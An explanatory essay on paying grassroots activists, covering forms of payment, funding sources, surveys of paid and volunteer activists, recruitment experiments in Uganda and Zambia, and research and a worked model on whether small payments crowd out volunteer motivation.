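# Does Paying Grassroots Activists Change Their Credibility and Staying Power?

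## What does it mean to pay a grassroots activist?

Grassroots activism is campaigning by ordinary people who don't hold office, usually where they live. An activist is someone who regularly gives a movement a substantial amount of time. Most activists are volunteers, who receive only repayment of their expenses. Others are paid, and many of these are organisers, who mainly recruit, train and coordinate other activists.

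In *The Mobilization of Paid and Volunteer Activists in the Neighborhood Movement*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1983) traced the practice of paying activists back at least two hundred years. She noted that socialists around 1900 argued at length over whether working-class movements should pay their leaders. Her colleague William Gamson had studied 53 American protest and reform groups from 1800 to 1945, and Oliver counted 33 that paid at least one person. The share ranged from 80 percent among occupational groups to 30 percent among socialist ones. The argument today is over whether people believe a paid activist as readily as an unpaid one, and whether she stays active longer.

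### Forms of payment

"Paid" covers very different arrangements. The smallest is repaying expenses, such as a train fare, the hire of a hall or a box of leaflets. The activist makes no money from this, so they still count as a volunteer. A project grant is a fixed sum for a particular piece of work, such as a film or a local conference. Part of it may cover the activist's own time, and the money ends with the project. A stipend is a small, regular payment, lower than a wage, that supports someone's activism while they live mainly on a job, a student loan or savings. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, has a stipend for activists.

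Subsistence pay covers only basic living costs, so that a person can work for a movement full time. Lawyers at the Public Interest Research Group, one of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's organisations, received subsistence pay of $4,500 a year in the early 1970s, according to the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1973) in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*.

Canvassers approach strangers at the door, in the street or by phone to ask for money, votes or support. Their wage, if they earn one, tends to depend on hours and results. Oliver and Marwell (1992), in *Mobilizing Technologies for Collective Action*, trace the modern paid canvass to 1974, when Mark Anderson of Citizens for a Better Environment copied the methods of door-to-door encyclopedia sales. Canvass directors paid a commission or bonus on the money raised and fired people who missed their quota. By the late 1980s a canvass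 often cost nearly as much as it raised, and its value lay in keeping a large body of trained organisers at work. The last form of payment is a salary, which makes the activist an ordinary employee, though perhaps one who earns less than she could outside the movement.

### Paying people to organise and paying people to turn up

Paying someone to organise a march is very different from paying people to march. Oliver and Marwell explain the difference by the kind of time each task needs. Lobbying requires getting to know officials and earning their trust, so one person working full time achieves much more than twenty people who each give two hours a week. A march needs many people at the same time, so one person marching for a thousand hours can't replace a thousand people marching for one hour.

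Money can easily buy the first kind of time, because that time can be organized as a job. It is less effective at buying the second kind, because few people with regular work want two hours of low-status employment, and they find an offer below their usual wage insulting. A crowd also impresses onlookers because everyone in it cared enough to come, and paying each marcher $20 would remove that evidence. Oliver and Marwell conclude that even if the offer filled the street, the payment would destroy the demonstration's political effect. They base this conclusion on reasoning and report no test of it, and they limit their account to white middle-class activists in the United States.

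Some cases fall in between. McCarthy and Zald observed that groups in the War on Poverty, the American anti-poverty programme of the 1960s, paid poor people to represent the poor. They expected organisations that rewarded participants to conceal it, because open self-interest undermines a movement's moral appeals. Concealment also defines astroturfing, in which a sponsored campaign is presented as spontaneous citizen action. Canvassers are hard to classify too, because they speak to the public in the movement's name and their wages may depend on how people respond.

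### Why movements need to reward anyone

Suppose a hundred households on a busy road want a pedestrian crossing, which would be worth £200 to each of them. If one resident spends an evening collecting signatures, she raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point. Her evening is worth £200 to the road as a whole, which is one percent of the crossing's total value of £20,000, but only £2 of that goes to her. If she values her evening at more than £2, she has reason to stay at home and let the neighbours do it, since she can use the crossing whether or not she helped. If every neighbour reasons the same way, nobody collects signatures.

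This is the free-rider problem. The economist Mancur Olson put it at the centre of the study of movements in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that groups need private rewards for those who help, or penalties for those who do not. A salary is one such reward. Oliver points out that people who earn money by pursuing a shared goal do not face the free rider's dilemma.

But many people collect signatures without pay, and a theory that recognises only money cannot explain why. In his 1973 book *Political Organizations*, summarised by Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished three kinds of incentive. Material incentives are money, or goods and services with a money price. Solidary incentives are the pleasure, status or companionship of meeting other people in a group. Purposive incentives are the satisfaction of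 serving a cause one values. On the busy road, a residents' association might offer the signature collector £30 for her evening, which is a material incentive. She might enjoy going round with a friend, which is a solidary incentive, or feel that a decent neighbour ought to help get the children across safely, which is a purposive one. Neither of these costs the association anything.

Payments to activists are hard to classify under Wilson's scheme. A wage looks like a material incentive, but Wilson noted that a movement salary can be a sacrifice for someone who could earn more elsewhere. The same subsistence payment may be a gain for a recent student and a steep loss for an engineer. If the engineer accepts it, the money can hardly be her reason for working on the cause, though it may make the work possible. An observer can therefore infer little about an activist's motive from the amount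 alone.

Paying activists doesn't remove the free-rider problem either. Somebody still has to provide the £30, and each household would rather the others paid. In one solution Oliver describes, people or institutions with strong views and more money than time hire activists instead of doing the work themselves.

### Where the money comes from

How much an activist is paid is a separate question from who pays. A stipend of £300 a month covers the same expenses whether it comes from members' subscriptions or from a billionaire, but the activist answers to different people in each case.

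Oliver sorts the sources of money by who controls them. Internal money comes from active members, through dues, donations or jumble sales. The paid activist depends on these members, so she can be expected to stay responsive to what they want. Sponsors are governments, foundations, churches, companies and wealthy individuals. An activist funded by sponsors has to impress the few powerful people who make the decisions and the institutional employees who handle applications. The third source, which Oliver calls the external market, is a large number of small gifts from people who take no other part. No single giver can tell the activist what to do, but she is exposed to recessions, rival appeals and shifts in public opinion.

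According to Oliver and Marwell, large donors are cheap to approach, but they usually force a group to change strategy when their own interests change, and their reporting rules increasingly hold it to the work they agreed to fund. Small donors exert almost no control but are expensive to reach. Corrigall-Brown's 2016 review of movement funding, abstracted in the University of Wisconsin reading list *Soc 924*, similarly warns that money from several kinds of funders, including companies and governments, can steer movements towards less confrontational action and more bureaucracy.

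McCarthy and Zald give an example from the American civil rights movement. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference both relied heavily on Jewish donors, and both acted to protect that support when charges of antisemitism arose. The more militant Congress of Racial Equality was more willing to appeal to its own base, and how much anyone earned played no part in the episode.

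In practice, the amount of pay and its source tend to be linked, because members' dues rarely cover a large staff and foundation grants often do. This makes their effects hard to separate in research. If a group with well-paid staff loses its volunteers, the cause may be the salaries, the foundation that funds them, or neither.

### Movements without members

The best-known argument about paid activism is McCarthy and Zald's, and it concerns organisations more than individuals. They doubted that the burst of protest in the 1960s showed Americans in general becoming more active. Many observers had drawn that conclusion, in line with sociologists' long-held view of a movement as a group of people with a shared grievance who supply the money, the labour and most of the leaders themselves. In a 1955 survey, 64 percent of adults belonged to no voluntary association, and in 1962 the figure was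 still above half. Voter turnout in the 1960s stayed within a few points of its 1950s level.

They argued that the supply of outside money had grown. Foundations, churches, government programmes and better-off individuals were giving more to causes, which made it possible to earn a living from activism and even make a career of it. Leaders could use this money to hire skilled staff instead of depending on volunteers, and television let them reach officials and the public without a crowd behind them. This, they argued, produced the professional social movement. Its leaders work full time, and it has few members, none, or members only on paper. It tries to change policy on behalf of a group it claims to represent, and much of its money comes from outside that group. An organisation of this kind is a professional movement organisation.

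One of their cases was the Citizens' Board of Inquiry into Hunger and Malnutrition in the United States. A trained staff ran it with money from a trade union, six foundations and an anti-poverty group, and won broad press coverage without involving hungry Americans. A less pure case was Common Cause, a general reform group that started with a reported $250,000 from wealthy backers. By its own count, it had 108,000 members paying $15 a year. The members' only serious influence over policy was the threat to stop paying, although by 1972 the group was also building local branches.

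Four years later, McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, turned the argument into a general theory. They were willing to assume that every society contains enough discontent to feed a movement, so movements rise and fall largely because of organisation and resources. They emphasised "conscience constituents", people who support a cause without standing to benefit from it, such as white donors to black civil rights groups. These supporters have more to give, but they care about many causes and switch between them. McCarthy and Zald also predicted that the more income an organisation has, the larger and more professional its staff will be.

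McCarthy and Zald themselves described much of their 1973 argument as inferential and speculative, and Gamson's historical groups show that paid staff long predate the 1960s. Oliver also separates having paid activists from lacking a real membership, which the phrase "professional social movement" ties together. Many organisations in the American neighbourhood movement of the 1970s had both paid activists and a real membership. The compiler of *Soc 924* considers some of the 1977 hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. Outside money may still let an organisation manage without active members, a possibility that can be checked case by case, but it does not follow that paid activists care less.

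### Credible to whom, and lasting at what level

An activist has at least three audiences. The public decides whether to listen, sign or give. Officials decide whether to meet her and whether to act. Fellow activists decide whether to follow her lead and keep working with her unpaid. Each may view her pay differently. A full-time lobbyist can win an official's trust by being reliable for years, while a volunteer in her own group resents that only she is paid.

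The NAACP faced a version of this problem when it chose lawyers. McCarthy and Zald recount that black lawyers had great symbolic value for the organisation, but that in the early days white lawyers had better training and did better in court. W. E. B. Du Bois, one of its founders, prioritised winning cases, which helped the group in court but weakened its standing as a black organisation.

Staying power can likewise mean that of the person, the chapter (a local or national group acting under a larger organisation's name) or the movement. McCarthy and Zald expected unstable funding to push professional activists from one group to another, so a person might work for a cause for decades but spend only two years with any one employer. A chapter can outlive the person who built it, and may have to, since the classic community organiser Oliver describes arrives from outside and leaves after a year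 or so. A movement can survive the closure of most of its chapters if a national office or a few committed people carry it on.

An answer that holds for one audience or level therefore may not hold for another, and what helps with one can do harm with another. Oliver and Mark Furman reached a similar conclusion in their 1989 study of the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist organisation, which *Soc 924* summarises. National offices need money and professionals, while local groups need activists who are drawn to local projects and find satisfaction in working for something they believe in. Donors who support the national office are not necessarily interested in local work, and local activists may resent sending money to headquarters, so an organisation finds it hard to be strong at both levels.

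## Are paid activists less committed than volunteers?

Sociologists have two theories of how people become activists, which lead to opposite predictions about paid activists. In the first, commitment grows by stages. Someone goes to a meeting, makes friends there, takes on a task and slowly drops other parts of her life, until most of the people she knows are in the movement. A paid activist has gone furthest in this process, because she also depends on the movement for her income. Lenin wanted professional revolutionaries to come from the most talented members of the mass movement. Oliver found that most writers in this tradition likewise picture paid activists as volunteers who rose through the ranks.

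The second theory is that people weigh the reasons for and against taking part. If a salary and belief in the cause both count in favor, someone who is paid needs less belief to do the same amount of work. A group that hires staff may therefore end up with people who would not have volunteered and who have weaker ties to the people they speak for.

### A survey of neighbourhood activists

Oliver tested these predictions at the 1979 convention of the National Association of Neighborhoods, an American coalition of local groups. The neighbourhood movement suited the test because its paid and unpaid activists often held similar positions. In city-wide coalitions, they served as equals, each representing a neighbourhood organisation.

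She collected 179 questionnaires, from about 30 percent of the people who had signed in. The respondents came from 52 cities and more than 110 organisations. Of those whose employment she could classify, 43 percent were paid activists. Three quarters of these worked for independent neighbourhood organisations and the rest for government agencies, but nearly all the independent organisations also depended on grants from government and foundations. If outside money cuts activists off from the people they represent, as McCarthy and Zald had suggested, it should have done so here.

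Oliver found that paid and volunteer activists were much alike in whether they had relatives in other households nearby, how many of their neighbours they knew, how much of their life they had lived in the area and whether they went to church. They were also much alike in how often they worked in elections and whether they belonged to other political groups. The paid activists knew slightly fewer of their neighbours, but that difference disappeared once she allowed for other traits.

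Paid activists stood further to the left than volunteers, had spent more of their adult lives as neighbourhood activists, and were more likely to have taken part in the movement against the Vietnam War. These traits tend to go together, so Oliver used regression to estimate how each one related to being paid while holding the others constant. With all her measures included, someone who had spent half their adult life in neighbourhood activism was about 20 percentage points more likely to be paid than an otherwise similar newcomer.

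The result for politics was less certain. Each step to the left on a four-point scale, from conservative to radical, was associated with a rise of about nine percentage points in the chance of being paid, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. It became statistically significant when Oliver dropped the weaker predictors from her model, a procedure that tends to make the remaining predictors look stronger than they are. Even then, those predictors accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in who was paid.

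Oliver also asked what the movement should concentrate on. Paid activists were no keener than volunteers to focus on specific neighbourhood problems, or to put local needs ahead of a wider struggle for social justice. She concluded that their commitment came from earlier movements and a broader political vision, which they could act on through the neighbourhood movement. Such activists might work hard and be loyal to the broader cause, yet be quite willing to leave an employer for another campaign.

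### The 1960s generation

Age was the strongest predictor of being paid. Among respondents who turned 18 between 1965 and 1969, 69 percent were paid activists, as were 58 percent of those who turned 18 in the five years before. The share was 36 percent in the next older group and 42 percent in the next younger one. Coming of age in the 1960s raised the chance of being paid by about 21 percentage points, even among people with the same politics and the same record of activism.

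Oliver explained this by when people start their careers. People usually choose an occupation in their late teens or early twenties, and the 1960s generation did so while the outside funding that McCarthy and Zald described was growing. Older activists with equally strong beliefs already had other jobs, and younger ones entered the job market as the funding was shrinking. In her account, commitment makes people want to be full-time activists, but how many of them can be depends on funding.

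This is more plausible than either theory alone, but her data can't establish it. Oliver surveyed people once and had no direct information on how their careers had developed. She assumed that a long history of activism leads to a paid post, but a salary may also have allowed someone to remain an activist for ten years while her unpaid colleagues gave up. Because the survey was done at a convention, it missed people who had taken a paid post, lost interest and left. Left-wing politics is also an imperfect measure of commitment, since a moderate who spends every weekend working on her street's drains may be more committed than a socialist who doesn't.

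The sample was also self-selected, because respondents chose to attend a national meeting and then chose to answer the survey. Oliver warned that they could represent only themselves. She argued that this selection affected paid and volunteer activists about equally, which would make comparing the two groups safer than generalising about all activists. But selection may have been stronger among volunteers, because attending a convention is part of the job for many paid organisers, while a volunteer may have to use her holiday. If so, the volunteers in the sample were unusually keen, and the survey would understate how much more committed the paid activists were than volunteers who did not attend.

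The survey is evidence against the simplest criticism of paid activists, that they take the work for the money and care less about politics than volunteers do. It does not show what would happen if a group that had relied on volunteers began to advertise paid posts.

### Advertising higher pay in Uganda

Offering pay may attract different people, so paid activists could differ from volunteers even if pay changes nobody's attitude. To detect this selection effect, a researcher has to vary the offer and see who responds. Economists have done this with community health workers, who visit their neighbours at home and try to persuade them to change their habits, much as a local organiser might.

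*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied recruitment by BRAC, a large development charity, in rural Uganda. BRAC wanted village women to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. It paid them no wage but let them sell soap, salt, cooking oil and simple medicines at a small profit. The work took about 15 hours a week.

Health promoters' earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could truthfully describe the same job in three ways. She randomly assigned one of three leaflets to each of 315 villages where BRAC was new. The first gave the most that health promoters earned, 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), the second gave the average, 30,000 ($9), and the third gave the minimum, 7,000 ($2). The actual pay terms were the same in every village. Her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), contains an earlier and longer account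 of the experiment.

The high-pay leaflet drew more applicants than the low-pay one, about 3 per vacancy against 2.2, but it attracted different women. Compared with the low-pay leaflet, it made women who had never volunteered in health three times as likely to apply, and those who had volunteered 36 percent less likely. When Deserranno later gave the recruits some money and invited them to donate part of it to a health charity, women recruited with the high-pay leaflet gave less than half as much as those recruited with the low-pay one.

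Deserranno argues that higher pay can deter women who want to help their village because they take it as a clue to what the job is. In a separate experiment with 6,844 women in other villages, those who saw the high-pay leaflet were 17 percent more likely to think that health promoters did the job for money and not to improve health. They also expected promoters to spend more of their working time selling. The average-pay leaflet did not change these beliefs, and it attracted women who were less public-spirited without clearly deterring the others.

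Over two years, 27 percent of the recruits dropped out. Compared with women recruited with the low-pay leaflet, the dropout rate was 14 percentage points higher among those recruited with the high-pay leaflet and 8 points higher among those recruited with the average-pay one. The low-pay group also visited more households and made more checks on mothers, while sales were about the same in all three groups. BRAC responded by presenting the job more as volunteering and playing down the earnings, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

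However, the difference in dropout has two possible causes. The high-pay leaflet attracted less public-spirited women, and it also led them to expect money that most never received. Deserranno argues that the first cause matters more, because the difference shrank by 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant once she allowed for how public-spirited each recruit was. Disappointment could account for much of the remaining 60 percent. An activist group that paid what it promised would not cause this disappointment.

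BRAC also filled fewer posts with the low-pay leaflet (95) than with the high-pay one (105). When Deserranno counted every village without a health promoter as receiving no visits, the low-pay villages still appeared to do better, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

### Advertising a career in Zambia

An experiment in Zambia found nearly the opposite. In 2010 the government created the post of community health assistant, to take over work that charities had often left to volunteers. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One read, "Want to serve your community?" The other advertised a chance to boost one's career and listed better-paid posts, such as nurse, that recruits might later reach. Neither mentioned a salary, and every recruit later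 received the same wage and the same information about promotion.

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. On average they also seemed somewhat less attached to their communities, although this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The strongest candidates showed no such difference, and local selection panels mostly chose from this group. The recruits from the two posters scored the same on attachment to the community. If the panels had picked applicants at random, the recruits from the career poster would have been slightly less attached.

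Recruits from the career districts then made 29 percent more household visits over 18 months and organised about twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children in the households they served was a quarter lower. These recruits were no more likely to leave, and about 82 percent of each group were still reporting visits after their first year. The rules barred anyone from applying for promotion in the first two years, so the ambitious recruits could not move up during the study. But by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for the training required for a higher post.

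Ashraf and colleagues explain the strong candidates' commitment by pointing to what they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a campaign group offers £1,200 a month for full-time work. Anna could earn £1,500 in another job, so she will accept only if working for the cause is worth at least £300 a month to her. Beth could earn £3,000, so it must be worth at least £1,800 a month to her. Now the group raises its offer to £2,000. Anna gains by accepting even if she doesn't care about the cause, but Beth will still decline unless the work is worth at least £1,000 a month to her.

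The higher offer therefore attracts uncommitted people with modest prospects. It also attracts some people like Beth, who would have refused £1,200 and may care more than many of those who accepted it. The effect on the group's commitment depends on whom it hires. If it hires the most capable applicants, it may gain skill without losing commitment. If it hires at random or takes everyone who applies, its average commitment may fall.

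### Why the results differ, and what carries over to activism

The results differ partly because of what applicants knew. Zambians were applying to their own government for a health job whose purpose was clear. Ugandan villagers had no experience of BRAC, and the job combined health visits with selling, so they took the advertised earnings as a clue to which part mattered. Deserranno gives this as a likely reason pay drove away public-spirited women in her experiment but not in others.

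The number of candidates to choose from mattered too. Zambia had more than seven applicants for each post, and panels could compare exam results and interview people. BRAC's officers in Uganda also looked for educated women who cared about the community, but they had only two or three applicants per vacancy. The Ugandan recruits also had reason to be disappointed, while any surprise in Zambia was more likely to be pleasant, because recruits who had answered the community poster learned during training that they could have a career as well.

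Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere under three conditions. Applicants must know that the work benefits others, selectors must be able to recognise ability, and capable people must have better-paid alternatives. A well-known campaign group probably meets the first, but a new group that opens with an offer of money may look more like BRAC. The second is harder to meet because no exam measures whether someone can keep a local group together. However, a movement, unlike a health ministry, can watch people work as volunteers before it pays them. The third holds for an experienced engineer or lawyer, but much less for a student looking for a first job.

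Neither experiment involved activists. Health workers don't have to oppose their government or keep to an unpopular demand, and their output is easier to count. Jobs were also very scarce in these areas. More than half of the Zambians with the required schooling had no paid work. Most importantly for a group considering a stipend, neither study varied what people were actually paid. Ashraf and colleagues cite an experiment in Mexico that came closer to testing this, in which Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found in 2013 that higher salaries for government posts attracted better-qualified applicants who were just as public-spirited.

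Evidence from Sierra Leone suggests that an organisation may gain little by changing how it recruits. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report "no good news" from attempts to improve the recruitment of frontline government workers. Financial incentives for workers already in post did help, with little sign that they crowded out unpaid motivation.

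### Low pay as a test of commitment

Many movements deliberately keep pay low so that only people who care about the cause will apply. This reasoning has some merit, because giving up £1,800 a month to work for a cause is better evidence of belief than anything an applicant could say in an interview.

Oliver found some evidence for this in her survey. If activist jobs pay less than other work, graduates give up the most income by taking them, so paid activists with degrees should have stronger beliefs than those without. On her four-point scale of left-wing politics, paid activists with degrees averaged 3.12 and those without averaged 2.53. The difference among volunteers was only half as large and could have been due to chance. Oliver called the evidence consistent with the idea but not strong confirmation.

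Low pay doesn't test everyone's commitment equally, because the same amount is a sacrifice for some people and a gain for others. A group that pays everyone the same may therefore learn very little about how committed its youngest recruits are.

Low pay can also exclude committed people who can't afford to take the job. For example, two people might each be able to earn £3,000 a month elsewhere but value the work enough to accept £1,200. Each needs £1,500 a month to live on. One has £10,000 in savings and can cover the gap for almost three years. The other has no savings and would run short in the first month, so she has to refuse, and the group may conclude that she cared less.

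Common signs of commitment have the same bias toward better-off people. Among the Ugandan women, Deserranno found that those with more education and larger houses were more likely to have volunteered in health and to put helping the community ahead of earning money. She suggested that better-off women had more time to volunteer, or could more easily say that money mattered less to them, so she adjusted for wealth in her analysis. A group that asks applicants for a record of unpaid work without making that adjustment may be selecting for wealth.

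In her experiment, advertising low pay did not appear to drive poorer women away, as recruits had similar incomes and education whichever leaflet they had seen. But the job was part-time and most recruits had other work, so they didn't need to live on what it paid. Low pay is more likely to deter poorer people when they have to live on it than when it is a small stipend.

Relying on volunteers also excludes people, because the work is unpaid. In Oliver's sample, 61 percent of activists had a college degree, and only 12 percent had jobs that left them little control over their time. Paying activists had not obviously opened the movement to people with less education, because paid activists were more likely than volunteers to have a degree. They were also not significantly more likely to belong to an ethnic minority. A salary lets someone without savings work for a movement full time, but only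 if the movement hires them.

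## Can a small payment weaken the will to act for free?

Pay can change who joins a movement, and it may also affect people who already volunteer. The offer of a reward can reduce their motivation to act for free, an effect called crowding out. This drop is easy to miss because the reward also gives them a new reason to act.

Suppose Maya hands out leaflets for six hours a week because she believes in the campaign. After her chapter starts paying her, she would do only four hours for the cause alone, but the money adds three, so she works seven. The payment looks like a success, even though her willingness to work for free has fallen by a third. If the money had added only one hour, she would work five hours, one fewer than before she was paid.

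### Why money might put people off

Economists usually expect people to do more of something when it pays better. Psychologists began to challenge this in the early 1970s. One of their explanations, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe in *Pay Enough* (1998), is that people judge their own motives partly as an outsider would. If Maya hands out leaflets in the rain without pay, she can conclude that she must care about the campaign. If she gets £20 for it, the money could also explain why she does it, and she may start to think of leafleting as a job.

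People can also judge a task by whether they are offered money to do it. People rarely pay for help with something enjoyable, so Maya may infer that the organisers find leafleting dull or can't get anyone else to do it. The Ugandan women in Deserranno's experiment drew a similar conclusion from the advertised earnings.

Gneezy and Rustichini think payment changes what people believe they have agreed to. Maya has no reason to ask what leafleting is worth per hour while it is a favour, but once the chapter offers her £2 an hour, she can compare that with a wage and see that it is low. On this account, even a substantial sum can do harm if it looks small beside what someone is giving up. They suggest that a professor who has to move to a smaller office might react worse to an extra $200 a month than to no compensation.

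A payment can also spoil the good impression that unpaid work makes. Maya's neighbours may admire her for giving up her Saturdays, but less so once they learn that she is paid. Bénabou and Tirole turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006).

### A model of pay and reputation

Carpenter and Myers (2010), in *Why volunteer?*, simplified the theory for a study of firefighters, and the version here follows theirs. It describes one activist's choice of how many hours to work, using these symbols:

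- e is the number of hours she works each week.
- c is how much she values what an hour of her work does for the cause.
- p is her payment per hour, and m is how much she values each unit of money.
- k is how quickly her time becomes more costly to her. The total cost of her hours is ke²/2, so each extra hour is harder to give up than the last.
- x is how much she gains when other people think she is devoted to the cause. It is larger when more people can see what she does.

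She chooses e to make the following as large as possible:

(c + mp)e + x × (other people's estimate of c) − ke²/2

Other people can see her hours and her payment, but they can't see c or m. If she works for nothing, they have no reason to think that she does it for the money. If she earns something, her long hours might mean that she is devoted or that she is short of cash, so they learn less about her devotion from each hour. Suppose that people differ as much in how they value money as in how they value the cause, and that the two are unrelated. Her best choice is then:

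e = (c + mp)/k + x/(1 + p²)

The first part is what she does for the cause and the money, and the second is what she does for her reputation. As p rises, the first part grows and the second shrinks. The table shows the result for an activist with c = 2, m = 1, k = 1 and x = 4.

| Payment per hour (p) | Hours for the cause | Hours for the money | Hours for her reputation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
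| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.15 | 7.15 |

A payment of 1 adds one hour but removes two that she had been working for her reputation. At 5, she has almost no reputation left to lose, and the money adds more hours than the loss of reputation removes. With these numbers, she works less for any payment between about 0.3 and 3.7 than she did for free.

Her belief in the cause stays the same in this example, since c is always 2. She works less because her effort now proves less to other people. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to self-respect, where she wants to convince herself, so the loss could also affect work that nobody sees.

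The fall also depends on how much she cares about her reputation. If x is 1 instead of 4, every increase in pay raises her hours. If x is 0, she works 2, 3 and 7 hours at the three payments in the table. The theory explains how a small payment could backfire, but we need evidence to know whether this happens.

### Collecting for charity at the door

The experiment closest to grassroots activism is one by Gneezy and Rustichini. Israel has several donation days a year, each devoted to a charity, when secondary-school students collect money door to door. The researchers studied 90 pairs of students aged about 16. They told every pair that the collection was important and that the amount each pair raised would be published. They then split the pairs into three groups of 30. Pairs in the first group were offered no payment, those in the second were promised 1 percent of what they collected, and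 those in the third were promised 10 percent.

| Offer | Pairs | Average collected (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 30 | 239 | 3 |
| 1 percent | 30 | 154 | 9 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 219 | 2 |

The pairs paid 1 percent raised 36 percent less than the unpaid pairs. Those paid 10 percent raised much more than those paid 1 percent, but no more than the unpaid pairs. The people who answered the door did not know whether the students were earning anything, so the difference probably came from how hard the students tried.

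Much of the gap between paid and unpaid pairs came from pairs who hardly tried. Among pairs who raised at least 100 shekels, unpaid pairs averaged 282 shekels, those paid 1 percent of what they raised averaged 247, and those paid 10 percent averaged 269. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the keenest collectors seem to have reacted to payment too. The ten most successful unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels, compared with 316 for the top ten pairs paid 1 percent.

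The experiment's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. If payment made no difference, a gap as large as the one between students offered nothing and those offered 1 percent would still turn up about one time in ten. The researchers also announced each offer to two groups of 15 pairs, and students normally collect with their school class, so one apathetic class or one poor neighbourhood could explain much of the gap. The statistical tests don't allow for this because they treat every pair as independent.

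The amounts were also tiny. A pair paid 1 percent of what they raised would have earned two shekels between them for collecting 200. An activist is less likely to find £300 a month insulting, although she might if she was giving up a well-paid job.

Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern in a 50-question quiz with 160 university students, split into four groups of 40 by rate of pay. Everyone received 60 shekels for attending. Students who got nothing more averaged 28 correct answers, while those who also got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23. The groups that got one shekel or three shekels per correct answer both averaged between 34 and 35.

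Few people expected a small payment to make performance worse. The researchers told another 53 students that they would earn a shekel for each question a partner got right, and let them choose whether to offer the partner a tenth of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay, which on average would have lowered the partner's score and left the student with less money. An organiser who introduces a token payment could make the same mistake in good faith.

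The two theories differ about the smallest payments. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a payment close to zero does almost no harm. Gneezy and Rustichini suspected that effort drops suddenly as soon as anyone mentions money, and that sums smaller than the ones they tried would reduce it even more. If they are right, a chapter takes most of the risk when it introduces its first payment, and raising the amount later should help.

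### Volunteers who already receive money

Longer-term evidence comes from volunteers in real organisations, some of whom receive small payments. In *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?* (1999), Frey and Goette reported that Swiss volunteers who received financial rewards worked less than those who did not. They took this as evidence that the rewards had undermined the volunteers' motivation.

But Frey and Goette did not decide who got paid. Organisations may offer money for the jobs that are hardest to fill, or to people who have little time to spare. In either case, paid volunteers would work fewer hours even if the money had no effect on them. Tassi and Voorintholt (2026), in *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers*, class the Swiss study and two similar Italian ones as correlational for this reason. They also cite a 2024 study of German sports clubs by Dallmeyer, Breuer and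 Feiler, who matched paid and unpaid volunteers with similar characteristics and found instead that payment appeared to increase hours and retention. Matching can't rule out hidden differences between the groups either.

Carpenter and Myers had better data on effort. Most fire departments in Vermont rely on volunteers, and some pay them a small stipend. Six departments supplied records of who turned out for each emergency call in 2005, and the researchers matched these to survey answers from 122 firefighters. To identify people who cared about their reputation, they asked who had paid extra for a special number plate. Most firefighters who bought one chose a design that advertised their service.

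Among firefighters with ordinary plates, those who received a stipend were about 16 percentage points more likely to turn out for a call. Among those with special plates, the stipend made no clear difference. This fits the model, in which pay motivates everyone but also lowers some people's reputations. For firefighters with special plates, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the stipend did not reduce turnout.

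This evidence is also correlational. With only six departments, anything else that set the paying ones apart could explain why their members turned out more. Comparing people with different plates within the same departments is safer, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Firefighters may also buy the plate because they are already very active, in which case the plate would be a better measure of their involvement than of their vanity.

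Carpenter and Myers found other signs that reputation matters most when people are watching. Firefighters with special license plates turned out for more calls, which the public can see, but reported no more hours of training, which usually takes place inside the station. Firefighters who gave more to charity in an experiment showed the opposite pattern. If activists are similar, paying someone to speak at rallies is more likely to crowd out her willingness to work for free than paying her to keep the membership list.

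The firefighters also reported nine more hours of non-training work a month than the call records showed. They may have spent some of that time on tasks such as maintaining equipment, but the gap is a reason for caution about any study that relies on volunteers' self-reported hours.

Tassi and Voorintholt came closer to isolating the effect of money. In 2013 Germany raised the amount that sports coaches and other instructors could receive tax-free for part-time work from €2,100 to €2,400 a year. German tax law treats this work as volunteering. Their study used tax records to compare people who had been receiving the old maximum with people receiving €1,000 to €2,000, whom the change was less likely to affect.

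The increase had no clear effect on how long people stayed. The estimated chance of leaving in a given year was about 10 percent higher, with a margin of error from about 5 percent lower to 29 percent higher. The increase therefore probably didn't improve retention much, and it may have reduced it modestly. Everyone in the comparison was already being paid, so the study can't show what happens when an organisation first pays its volunteers.

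Other field studies they cite have equally mixed results. Payments appeared to backfire for recycling and for reporting absent colleagues, but encouraged people to give blood and review papers for an economics journal, at least temporarily. Crowding out can also occur without showing in total output. In an experiment with paid workers, Huffman and a co-author found that even strong performance pay displaced some of the workers' other reasons for making an effort, though a minority said the pay strengthened those reasons.

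### What happens after the money stops

A group that can fund stipends for only one year also needs to know what its activists will do after the stipends end. The classic psychology experiments are relevant because they measured motivation after a reward had ended. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle over three sessions. In the second session, he paid one group for solving it and paid the other nothing. In the third, he paid nobody, and the students he had paid before spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

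Dozens of similar experiments followed, and psychologists disagreed about how to combine their results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 of the experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce motivation. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 in 1999 and concluded that money and other tangible rewards usually do. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, for which people had little motivation to lose.

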